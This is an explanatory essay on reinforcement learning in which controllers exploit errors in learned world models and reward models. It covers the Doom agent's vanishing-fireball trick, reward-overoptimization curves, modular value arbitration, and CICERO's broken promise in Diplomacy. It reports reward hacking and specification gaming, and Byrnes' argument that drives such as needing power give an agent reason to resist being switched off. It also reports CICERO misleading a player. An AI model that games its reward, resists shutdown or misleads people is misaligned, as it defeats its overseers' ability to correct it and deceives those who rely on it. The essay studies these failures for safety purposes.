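Suppose a world model predicts the value of 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, and its errors are random with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A controller that picks the plan with the highest prediction will typically choose one rated about 3.2 and still get 0. With only 10 plans, the highest prediction would average about 1.5. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the highest prediction tends to have a larger error when the controller compares more plans.

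A controller can learn to exploit another network's error only if the error recurs whenever the controller returns to the same state. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that when policies learn from imagined experience, random noise in the reward doesn't bias the training gradient if it averages to zero, and more practice runs reduce its effect.

These errors tend to be largest in states where the world model has little data, and a controller keeps reaching such states as its behavior changes. The survey *World Models* (2026) adds that small errors accumulate over successive predictions, until the predicted future is internally consistent but physically impossible.

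### Practicing inside a learned game

The best-known example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which builds game-playing agents from three networks. The vision network compresses each frame into a short vector $z$. The memory network takes $z$ and the latest action, updates an internal state $h$, and outputs a probability distribution for the next $z$. The controller is a single layer that computes the action as $a = W[z\ h] + b$.

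| Network | Weights for car racing | Weights for Doom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision | 4,348,547 | 4,446,915 |
| Memory | 422,368 | 1,678,785 |
| Controller | 867 | 1,088 |

"World Models" trained its networks in sequence, starting with 10,000 recorded runs of random play. The vision network learned to compress the frames into vectors and rebuild them, and the memory network then learned to predict those vectors. The controller was trained last, with an evolution strategy, which tries many sets of weights and moves toward those that score best. This method needs no gradients, but it works well only for up to a few thousand weights.

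The racing controller trained in the real game and used the other two networks only to interpret the images. It scored 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. When given only $z$, it scored 632 and wobbled on sharp corners.

In the Doom task, the player has to dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Here the memory network also predicted whether the player would die in the next frame, so it could replace the game completely. The controller trained only in this learned version.

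In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that sometimes kept the monsters in the learned game from firing at all. It could also make a fireball vanish as it began to form by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually takes the agent to states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received $h$, which gave it access to the internal state of the learned game as well as what a player would see.

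The remedy was to make the learned game more random. A setting called temperature controls how much the next $z$ varies when it is sampled from the memory network's distribution. The table gives average survival times.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
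| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | n/a | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the learned monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so the game was broken more than exploited and the controller had nothing to learn. At higher temperatures, tricks became less reliable and the controller had to learn to dodge. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less. Scores in the learned game were highest where the real scores were lowest, so a builder has to choose the temperature by running trials in the real game.

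### How current systems train these parts

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a much larger agent, Dreamer 4, to play Minecraft. It has 2 billion weights and learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practicing in the game. Training has three phases:

1. A compression network learns to rebuild video frames that have parts hidden. The builder freezes it and trains a world model to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
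2. Small output networks learn to predict the recorded actions and the reward for each task, while the world model continues to train on prediction.
3. The builder freezes the world model, adds a critic, and improves the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined games that start from recorded situations.

Two features of this design make exploitation harder. In the third phase, a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy that imitated people, so it mostly stays in situations covered by the world model's training data. The policy also learns only whether an outcome was better or worse than the critic expected, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this to balance different tasks, but it probably also limits the effect of a single greatly overrated outcome.

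Half of the training sequences show a player completing a task. The world model's prediction loss leaves these out "to avoid optimistic generations", because a model trained on too many successes would predict success too often. The world model also isn't given the current task, so its predictions can't shift toward the agent's goal.

In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 crafted an iron pickaxe 29 percent of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7 percent of the time. An agent built on the VLM Gemma 3, trained only to imitate, reached the iron pickaxe in 11 percent of games. Practice inside the world model also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, most of all at the hardest steps. Those scores come from the real game, so the policy had learned more than how to exploit the world model's errors. The world model still has faults that a policy could exploit. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds,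 and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

The previous version, Dreamer 3 (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023), kept playing the real game while it learned, so real results could correct an overoptimistic prediction. Dreamer 4 gave up this correction because letting a half-trained robot practice in the real world is often unsafe. Some robot systems have since restored it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which improves a VLA by reinforcement learning inside a world model and then uses the updated policy's runs to refine that model. This helps because a fixed world model fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

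### How accurate a world model has to be

A more accurate world model leaves the controller less to exploit, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that accuracy alone rarely removes the problem. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real ranking is the reverse. Unless the gradients of the predicted score and the real score point in the same direction, some small change to the policy will raise the predicted score and lower the real one. When policies can vary continuously, a model avoids such reversals only if its ranking of all policies exactly matches the real one or it gives every policy the same score. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states and actions.

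Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a controller can plan without a large one. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what follows an action. No reversal can exceed $\epsilon$ in both the model and reality as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

$$H = \frac{(1+\epsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\epsilon)^2 + 4\epsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

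With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps means reducing $\delta$ to 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far requires a model 100 times as accurate.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and a particular controller may do much better. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. On a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, its predicted and actual rewards stayed close over 30 test episodes. The short horizon and replanning probably explain this, although other tasks may be harder to predict.

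### Accurate predictions of the wrong things

A world model can also fail the controller by being accurate about things that don't matter. Suppose a simple video game has images of 10,000 pixels, 10 of which show the ball. The ball's pixels have a value of 1 and the rest are 0. The world model is trained to reduce the average squared error per pixel.

| Prediction | Average squared error | Useful for hitting the ball? |
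| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball missing, background perfect | 0.0010 | No |
| Ball in the wrong place, background perfect | 0.0020 | Only if it is close |
| Ball correct, background too bright by 0.05 | 0.0025 | Yes |

The useful prediction has the worst score. Leaving out the ball adds half as much error as drawing it in the wrong place, so a model that is unsure where the ball will go can lower its error by leaving it out. If errors on ball pixels counted 100 times as much, the missing ball would have an error of 0.1 and the bright background would still have an error of 0.0025. To set that weight, the builder would have to know in advance that the ball matters.

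*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that researchers repeat this mistake when they judge video models mainly by image quality. Conversely, some visible errors do no harm. Ha and Schmidhuber's vision network often got the number of monsters wrong, yet the controller still learned to dodge.

Lambert and colleagues also tracked other models during training. On the cart-and-pole task, the reward peaked at a very different time from when prediction error on held-out data was lowest. For some types of model, the reward later fell while the error was still slowly improving. Keeping the version with the lowest error may therefore mean discarding one that earns more reward.

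One simple repair gives each training example the weight $c\,e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from an expert's path through the task and $c$ is a constant, so that errors near the path count most. In tests, this helped when there was little training data, but results varied more with larger datasets. A model trained only on points very close to the path did worse, because the controller sometimes strayed from it. The repair also requires an expert's path, and a builder who already has one may not need a world model to find it.

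Checking more predictions doesn't always expose the problem. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies world models that a language model writes as computer programs, and finds that a program can pass a test on sampled moves and still lead to a loss. If a faulty rule affects a share $p$ of moves, a test of $n$ independent moves misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A test of 1,000 moves would miss a rule that affects one move in 1,000 about 37 percent of the time, even though a single such move could decide a game.

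### Four families of repair

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts the fixes from 46 papers into four categories.

**Distribution correction** changes how much each recording counts in training. Old recordings come from old policies, and one reviewed study found that models trained equally on all recordings performed worst on the newest ones. Its method gives more weight to recordings from policies similar to the current one. Other methods weight each recorded state by an estimate of how often the current policy would visit it. These weights improved results on simulated robots, but the builder has to estimate them, usually with another network.

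**Control as inference** treats task success as an observed fact and works out which actions and events would best explain it. This gives the world model and the policy a common objective, as in *Mismatched No More*.

**Value equivalence** requires the world model to predict only what affects the value of a state. An early version reduces

$$\big|\,V(s') - \mathbb{E}[V(\hat s')]\,\big|^2,$$

where $s'$ is the real next state, $\hat s'$ is the predicted one, and $V$ is the critic's estimate of future reward. In the ball game, a slightly bright background would then cost nothing unless it changed the critic's estimate. MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi, belongs to this family. The weakness is that the critic may be wrong, particularly early in training, and the world model then learns to agree with its errors.

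A related method called RAMBO adds a term to the world model's loss. While the model learns to fit the recordings, this term lowers the value of the imagined states that the policy reaches. The model's predictions therefore become pessimistic where it has no data, so the policy has less to gain from exploiting errors there. RAMBO had the best overall results in its paper's comparison of methods on four simulated robot tasks with fixed recordings.

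**Differentiable planning** puts the world model inside the planning calculation and trains it on the outcome, using gradients that pass through the whole plan. This is the most direct fix because every part is trained for the same result. One such method matched an early Dreamer on two tasks with about a tenth of the experience. But the calculation takes a lot of compute, and researchers have used these methods mainly on small problems.

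In several of the value-equivalence and differentiable-planning studies, the gains appeared when the world model was deliberately small or when the researchers added irrelevant information. A large model with plenty of data can predict both the details that matter for decisions and those that don't, which may explain why ordinary prediction still works so well in large systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the Dreamer systems train their world models to match recordings, regardless of how the predictions affect decisions. When the developers of Dreamer 3 removed each of its training signals in turn, they found that its representations depended mostly on this general prediction task and less on predicting rewards.

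### One objective for the model and the controller

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derived an objective that the world model and the policy can both maximize. The policy practices inside the world model, but it receives the modified reward

$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r + \log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $p$ is the real probability of the next state and $q$ is the model's probability. The middle term is a penalty when the model considers an event more likely than it really is. They prove that the total modified reward is never higher than the logarithm of the real expected reward. A policy with a high score inside the model is therefore sure to do well in reality, which the ordinary objective can't guarantee.

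Since $p$ is unknown, the middle term is estimated with a classifier trained to tell real events from predicted ones. If the classifier gives an event a probability $C$ of being real, the middle term is approximately $\log(C/(1-C))$. An event that looks equally likely to be real or predicted gets no penalty, while one with a 1 percent chance of being real gets a penalty of about 4.6. With a classifier trained on real Doom recordings, a fireball that vanished in midair would probably get a heavy penalty.

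The world model that maximizes this objective is optimistic by design. In one simulated task, it predicted that a puck would slide toward the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it. The penalty offsets the benefit of such predictions, so the bound still holds. In a small grid world, a model too coarse to represent the walls properly led the policy into a wall without the penalty, but the policy went around the wall when the penalty was included.

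The guarantee didn't hold in larger tasks. It requires a perfect classifier, and the penalty discourages the policy from exploring places where the model is wrong, which are often where new data would help the model most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty from the policy's reward and kept only the new way of training the world model. This version did about as well as a standard method on three walking and running tasks, and better on all four tasks with a robot hand. In a separate drawer-opening task, the standard method's critic produced very large values, a sign of exploitation, while their critic stayed more accurate. Value-weighted training in the style of Lambert and colleagues did poorly on the one hand task where they tested it.

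### When the goal is a learned network

A controller can exploit errors in the network that defines its goal, just as it can exploit errors in a world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of an exploited world model has an equivalent case in which the world model is right and the reward is wrong. The reverse isn't true, so a controller with a perfect world model could still exploit some errors in the reward.

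In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent that depends heavily on such a network. An actor uses a world model to search for the actions with the lowest total predicted cost, which comes from two modules. The intrinsic cost module measures things such as "pain" from overloaded joints, "hunger" for battery power, curiosity, and discomfort at human suffering. LeCun keeps this module fixed so that learning can't gradually corrupt the agent's basic drives. The other module, a trainable critic, predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later, so the actor doesn't have to simulate the distant future.

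Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of agents of this type, argues that the design leaves a central problem unsolved. His argument has four steps:

1. Some of the fixed drives work against human control. An agent that has to avoid running out of power, or to satisfy its curiosity, will do better if nobody can switch it off.
2. Other drives would have to make the agent care about people, and nobody knows how to specify them. Byrnes guesses at a method in which people label video frames for signs of human joy or pain. A network learns to predict the labels, and the builder freezes it as part of the intrinsic cost.
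3. The actor's search will find situations that this network misjudges. For instance, the agent might make videos with odd textures that the network scores as extreme human happiness.
4. The critic adds errors of its own, because it has to judge imagined plans unlike anything that has happened. The search will favor plans whose cost it underestimates.

Byrnes concludes that nobody has a strong reason to expect such an agent to be safe. This claim is weaker than predicting disaster, and it means the builder has to show that the agent is safe.

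The first step applies only to an agent that can foresee a shutdown and plan around it, which is the ability LeCun is aiming for. Byrnes thinks removing the three drives wouldn't be enough. The agent may need curiosity to gather data for its world model, and almost any lasting goal gives an agent a reason to keep running.

The second step is the least certain, because LeCun wrote only a few phrases about the social drives and Byrnes had to fill in the method himself. LeCun may have meant the cost module to take the world model's representation as input instead of raw images. That creates a different problem, because the world model keeps learning. A fixed cost network would receive vectors whose meaning had changed, like a controller joined to an encoder from another training run.

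Experiments support the last two steps best. The controller that learned to put out imaginary fireballs had only 1,088 weights, so exploitation doesn't require a capable agent. Levy and colleagues saw the failure described in the fourth step when a critic gave high values to subgoals that the robot couldn't reach in time. In both cases changing the training method helped, but the researchers could see the failure because they had a real score to compare against.

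One reply from critics of the argument is to train the cost network on a better target, such as how well-informed people would judge an outcome if they had considered it before the agent acted. Byrnes agrees that such improvements are easy to find, but he knows of none that would justify confidence. Another reply is to slow the world model's learning so that the cost network, and people's understanding of both, can keep up. This would reduce the drift in the representation, but the agent would adapt slowly.

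Others point out that the modular design makes the agent easier to inspect. The agent chooses an action because it predicts that the action will lead to a particular low-cost result, and another network could translate that predicted result into words. Byrnes expects this to be extremely difficult, but even harder in other designs. LeCun compares safety to making jet engines and cars reliable, which engineers achieve through continuous refinement. That approach works if failures are visible and the builder can recover from them. It works less well if the agent can prevent its builder from correcting it, so Byrnes wants the problem solved before the rest of the research program continues.

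### How far to optimize a learned reward

The most precise measurements of what happens when a policy exploits a learned goal come from work on language models. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect with a "gold" reward model in place of people. A second reward model, the proxy, learned from the gold model's judgments, and the language model learned to produce answers that the proxy scored highly.

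Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. This is the measure that Philion and colleagues used to compare driving plans. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on such things as the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. The slope is $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$. It reaches zero at

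$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ as an illustration. The peak is then at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |

Training achieves more than half of the best possible gain by a KL divergence of 1, but further training eventually removes the whole gain. The KL divergence at which the score peaks is very sensitive to the quality of the proxy. If $\beta$ fell from 0.40 to 0.35, the peak would move to a KL divergence of about 41 and the best score would rise to 2.24.

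A larger policy gained less from this training but overoptimized by about the same amount. In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original policy limited how far the policy moved. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The similar penalty in Dreamer 4 may work better, because staying near recorded behavior also keeps the policy where the world model has data, but the paper's results don't isolate the penalty's effect.

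Later studies mostly extended the curve. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods well, so the problem remains even without a separate reward model. Correcting for a bias toward long answers didn't help and may have made the problem worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed a new law that includes the number of human comparisons. With a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

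A builder can also collect new judgments on the changed policy's output and retrain the reward model, much as World-VLA-Loop updates its world model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows overoptimization but helps less with each round.

The numbers from language models won't carry over to a robot, whose policy, rewards and data are all different, but the method of measurement will. While the controller trains on a learned score, the builder can pause training at intervals, run the controller on the real task, and plot the real score against the learned one. If the learned score keeps rising after the real score has leveled off, the builder should go back to the best earlier version of the controller and collect new data from the states the latest version visits.

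## Resolving conflicts between networks with different goals

A controller can exploit the errors in a single learned goal. An agent with several goals has a further problem, because the goals may call for different actions and it has only one body. A robot clearing a table might also have to recharge its battery and keep out of people's way.

The usual approach combines the rewards for all the goals into one number and trains one network on it. A builder can instead give each goal its own network and let an arbiter, such as a simple rule or another network, choose the action. This division can make each network's task much smaller. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single network has to learn $25^3 = 15{,}625$ arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf. If one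 network handles the food and another handles the wolf, each needs only the rabbit's position and one other, so it has $25^2 = 625$ arrangements to learn.

### Adding up the values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an arbiter that adds. For each action $a$ in state $s$, network $j$ estimates a Q-value, $Q_j(s,a)$, which is the total discounted reward it predicts for its own goal. The arbiter then picks

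$$\arg\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s,a).$$

They argue that this works better than having each network recommend an action. The illustrative numbers below suggest one reason.

| Move | Value for clearing the table | Value for the battery | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Straight on | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If each network sent only its best move, the arbiter would have to choose between left and right. Because the networks send values for the moves, the arbiter can find one that serves both goals well.

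Adding the Q-values makes sense only if the agent's overall goal is a sum of the separate goals. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this no longer works when the goals are combined nonlinearly. For example, a builder might want to judge the robot by the goal it serves worst, which the sum of the Q-values would not measure.

### How the agent ends up waiting forever

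The value of an action depends on what the agent does afterward, so each network's training has to include an assumption about who chooses the next action. In ordinary Q-learning, the training target for network $j$ is

$$r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(s', a'),$$

where $r_j$ is the reward for its goal and $s'$ is the next state. This target assumes that network $j$ will choose the next action itself. In fact the arbiter will choose it, so a more accurate target is

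$$r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s', a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s', a').$$

Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent learns the best policy if each network uses Sarsa, an algorithm that updates its values with the action the agent actually takes next. With Q-learning, the agent behaves worse than it could.

A small example shows how much worse. Suppose three goals lie one step north, east and west of the agent, each worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent moves north, it earns 1 at once, but the other two goals are then two steps away. The network for each of those goals calculates its value as if the agent will head straight there and collect the reward on the third step, when it is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the agent waits, each of the three networks calculates its value as if the agent will reach that network's goal on the next step.

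| | North | East | West | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move north, as the networks estimate it | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.62 |
| Wait, as the networks estimate it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.70 |
| Move north, then really collect the others | 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 2.47 |
| Wait one step, then really collect all three | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 2.22 |

The arbiter picks waiting. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it picks waiting again, and the agent never earns anything. The estimate of 2.70 counts three futures that can't all happen, since the agent can't go north, east and west at the same time.

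Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state like this an attractor. A state is an attractor if

$$\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s,a) < \gamma \sum_j \max_a Q_j(s,a),$$

which here means $2.62 < 0.9 \times 3$. They prove that an agent of this kind prefers to stay in a state, if it can, exactly when the state is an attractor. An agent that can't stand still may be trapped too, by moving around within a group of such states without ever reaching a goal.

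They compare the problem to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water, but an attractor can form even when one option is better. Suppose the agent has two goals and the episode ends when it reaches either one. Going to a goal scores $r_1$ or $r_2$, and waiting scores $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent waits unless one goal is worth at least nine times as much as the other. Adding randomness doesn't remove the problem, because the networks' estimates are still highest for waiting.

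### Four ways to get the agent moving

**Lowering the discount factor** can prevent attractors. In the three-goal example, moving scores $1 + 2\gamma^2$ and waiting scores $3\gamma$, so the agent waits only if $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.4$, moving scores 1.32 and waiting scores 1.20, so the agent moves. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur in a predictable world if the agent can undo every action, no reward is negative, and $\gamma$ is at most $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of actions. With four possible moves, the limit is one third. However, a low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. At $\gamma = 0.4$, a reward ten steps away has only about 0.01 percent of its full weight.

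**Choosing goals that no action can set back.** There are no attractors if every network rates every action at least as highly as losing a turn. Some scheduling tasks meet this condition because work on one job doesn't undo work on another. Navigation doesn't meet it, because a step toward one place is often a step away from another.

**Assuming that future actions are random** gives all the networks the same assumption, so their values add up correctly and attractors disappear. But it also makes the agent too cautious. The agent may refuse to cross a bridge because a random walk would probably end in the water. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues built an agent that used separate value estimates for each part of the reward to beat human performance at the video game Ms. Pac-Man. According to Laroche and colleagues, that agent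 relied on the random-action assumption and divided the game into hundreds of subtasks.

**One method trains each network on the assumption that the arbiter will choose the agent's actions.** Laroche and colleagues prove that this assumption leads to the best overall policy if every network receives the full state. If each network receives only the part relevant to its goal, it has to estimate the arbiter's choice, and the guarantee no longer holds. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes a later method, RD², that uses the same training target.

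Laroche and colleagues compared these assumptions in Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 pieces of fruit and two ghosts that move at random. Each piece of fruit earns 1 point, and touching a ghost loses 10. Each possible fruit position had its own small learner, which received only the player's position and whether that fruit was still there. When each learner assumed that it would choose the next action and $\gamma$ was 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With $\gamma$ at 0.4, the same design played almost perfectly. Learners that predicted the arbiter's choice did nearly as well with $\gamma$ at 0.9. Learners that assumed random actions rarely ate all the fruit.

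The low discount factor worked well only because the rewards had no noise. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the learners that predicted the arbiter's choice did better than those with the low discount factor, even with 100 times as much noise variance.

One advantage of the mistaken assumption is that its values are easy to learn. They depend only on the distance to each piece of fruit, whereas the correct values depend on the best order in which to visit all the pieces. Laroche and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples from a small fruit-collecting task. The flawed values were the easiest to fit, and agents trained on them did better than agents trained on the correct values, except when $\gamma$ was close to 1.

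### An agent with four bodily needs

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, used the design that Russell and Zimdars had warned against, and it worked well. Their simulated animal lives on a grid and has four needs, such as food and water, each met by a resource concentrated in a different part of the grid. Each need has a level that starts at 0.5 and should be at 5. The level falls by 0.004 every step and rises when the animal reaches the matching resource. The animal can move in four directions, and its networks receive the resource levels in the nine nearest squares and the state of all four needs. It has one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

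One version of the animal has a single Q-learning network with 1,024 units in each hidden layer. The other has four networks with 500 units each, one per need, and an arbiter that adds their values. Both versions have about 1.09 million weights and a discount factor of 0.5.

The single network needed a long period of random exploration to do well, but the four-network agent matched or beat the best single networks with only 1 percent random actions from the start. Dulberg and colleagues explain that when the agent follows one network's goal, it goes to places that are new to the other three, so pursuing one need provides exploration for the rest. The four-network agent also settled at the right levels sooner, while the single network overshot at first.

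Halfway through the animal's life, the researchers fixed one need's level at 20, far above anything in its experience. Over 50 runs, the four-network agent kept the other three needs steady, while the single network's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the journal version of the study, confirmed both advantages in a wider range of environments and found that the modular agents also coped well as the number of needs grew.

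The agents differed in their rewards as well as in their number of networks, which probably affected the test with the fixed need. If $d_i$ is the distance of need $i$ from its target, the single network was rewarded for reducing

$$\sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4},$$

whereas each separate network was rewarded for reducing its own $d_i^2$. Suppose three needs are on target and the animal corrects the fourth, which was off by 1. Either kind of agent earns a reward of 1. Now fix another need at 20, which is 15 above its target. By the published formula, the same correction earns the single network only $\sqrt{15^4 + 1} - 15^2 \approx 0.002$, while the separate network still earns 1. The single network had lost nearly all its incentive to look after the other needs. A fairer comparison would reward it for reducing the sum of the four squared distances.

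Dulberg and colleagues did not report any waiting, although each of their networks assumed that it would choose the next action. Several features of the task probably prevented it:

- The discount factor was 0.5, the value at which moving and waiting tie in the three-goal example. They chose it because it suited the single network best.
- The animal had no action for staying where it was.
- Needs kept growing, so a balance between them couldn't last.
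- The squared distances gave the most neglected need the most influence. Raising a level by 0.1 earns 0.79 if the need is 4 below its target, but only 0.19 if it is 1 below.

None of these features guarantees that the agent will avoid attractors. A builder who copies the design with a discount factor of 0.99 could easily bring the problem back.

Mahajan and Seymour (2025) later tested the summing rule on a simpler problem in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*. Their agent makes a two-step choice between paths that lead to different amounts of two juices. When both juices are equally important, the left path is worth 3.5 and the right path 4.5. But the values from separate Q-learning networks summed to 5 for both paths, because each network calculated its values as if it would control the second step. The agent therefore had no reason to prefer the better path. This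 is a milder form of the waiting failure, since the agent still gets some juice.

Mahajan and Seymour also found a weakness in Sarsa, which Russell and Zimdars had recommended. Sarsa values describe the agent's current behavior, so they go out of date when its priorities change. While the agent pursued the second juice, its estimate for the first became inaccurate, and it was slow to switch back. They suggest soft Q-learning, which replaces the value of the best next action with a smoothed average over all the actions and penalizes departures from a default policy. Values learned separately this way can be combined without error, but only for a matching smoothed combination of the rewards, not for their plain sum. Their tests were small simulations meant to explain learning in the brain.

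### Goals measured on different scales

Even when the values are accurate, their sum depends on the scale of each network's rewards. Suppose the rabbit's food network gives 0.9 for approaching some food and 0.4 for backing away, while the wolf network gives 0.3 and 0.6. The totals are 1.2 for approaching and 1.0 for backing away, so the rabbit approaches. If the wolf network's rewards were ten times as large, the totals would be 3.9 and 6.4, and the rabbit would back away even though the wolf is no more dangerous.

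Simpkins and Isbell tested this by multiplying the wolf network's rewards by ten. Under the summing rule, the rabbit's final score fell well below its earlier level. They also describe a proof that no arbiter can meet five requirements at once if there are three or more actions. The arbiter would have to accept any set of networks, pick an action that every network prefers, keep irrelevant options from affecting the choice between two others, ignore changes in reward scale, and prevent any one network from always deciding. These requirements conflict for the same reason that no voting system is perfect. The summing rule doesn't meet the requirement about scale.

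Their own arbiter, Arbi-Q, learns to choose which network controls the next step. It never uses the networks' values directly, so the tenfold change made no difference to its score. But the builder has to write a separate reward for it that covers every goal. For the rabbit, this was 1 for finding food, 0.5 for each step spent safely without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf. Arbi-Q also can't choose a compromise such as "straight on" in the earlier table unless some network ranks that move first.

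*World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts policies trained for different objectives on the same scale. A world model predicts where each candidate policy would lead, and a single value function scores all the predictions. This works only if the world model's predictions are reliable.

Networks can also bid for control in an auction. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) uses the example of a robot that feeds cats in a shelter, where cats may appear or wander off at any time. Each cat has its own copy of the same policy, which outputs a move and a bid. The copy with the highest bid controls the robot for a fixed number of steps and receives a penalty proportional to its bid.

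The penalty makes a policy bid according to how much it would lose by waiting. Suppose one cat is about to leave, and its policy expects a reward of 0.8 with control and 0.1 without, a difference of 0.7. Another cat is asleep next to its bowl, and its policy expects 0.9 with control and 0.8 without, a difference of only 0.1. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit bid, the sleeping cat's policy has nothing to gain by bidding more than 1, so the departing cat's policy can win with a bid of 2. Shabadi and Mallik prove that when the policies bid optimally against each other, the one with the most to gain wins, as long as its lead is large enough and the maximum bid is high enough.

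An auction also prevents the waiting in the three-goal example, because no single network ranks waiting highest. However, if control switches between networks too often, the robot may turn back before it reaches any cat. In tests on the cat task and two Atari games, agents trained with the auction did substantially better than single policies trained on all the goals. When a goal appears or disappears, the builder only has to add or remove a copy of the policy. This works best when the goals are of the same kind, as they were in these tests. If one policy's rewards were ten times as large, its potential gain would be too, so an auction between unrelated goals would still have the problem of scale.

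### Plans and promises in CICERO

In CICERO, Meta's 2022 system for playing the board game Diplomacy, the conflict was between what the agent said and what it did. Diplomacy players negotiate in private, one to one, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta built CICERO from a planning module and a dialogue network. The planning module used the board and the conversations to predict the other players' moves, and chose CICERO's moves in response. It then gave the dialogue network an "intent", the planned moves for CICERO and for the player receiving the message. The dialogue network was trained on messages from human games, labeled with moves that matched them, so it could write a message to fit an intent. Filters then removed messages that were nonsense, that didn't fit the planned moves, or that would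 probably weaken CICERO's position.

These checks linked each message to the current plan, but CICERO kept revising its plan as new messages arrived. The following example shows how a promise can fail. CICERO is playing France, and the numbers for the planner's estimated chance of winning are invented.

| | Support England | Attack England | Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any message | 0.30 | 0.26 | Support |
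| After England replies that it will leave its coast unguarded | 0.31 | 0.38 | Attack |

CICERO promises to support England while that is its plan, so the message passes the filter. England believes the promise and moves its defenses elsewhere, which makes an attack worthwhile. The planner then switches to attacking, and CICERO breaks its promise. England is misled even though every message matched the plan when CICERO sent it.

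### Whether CICERO deceived people

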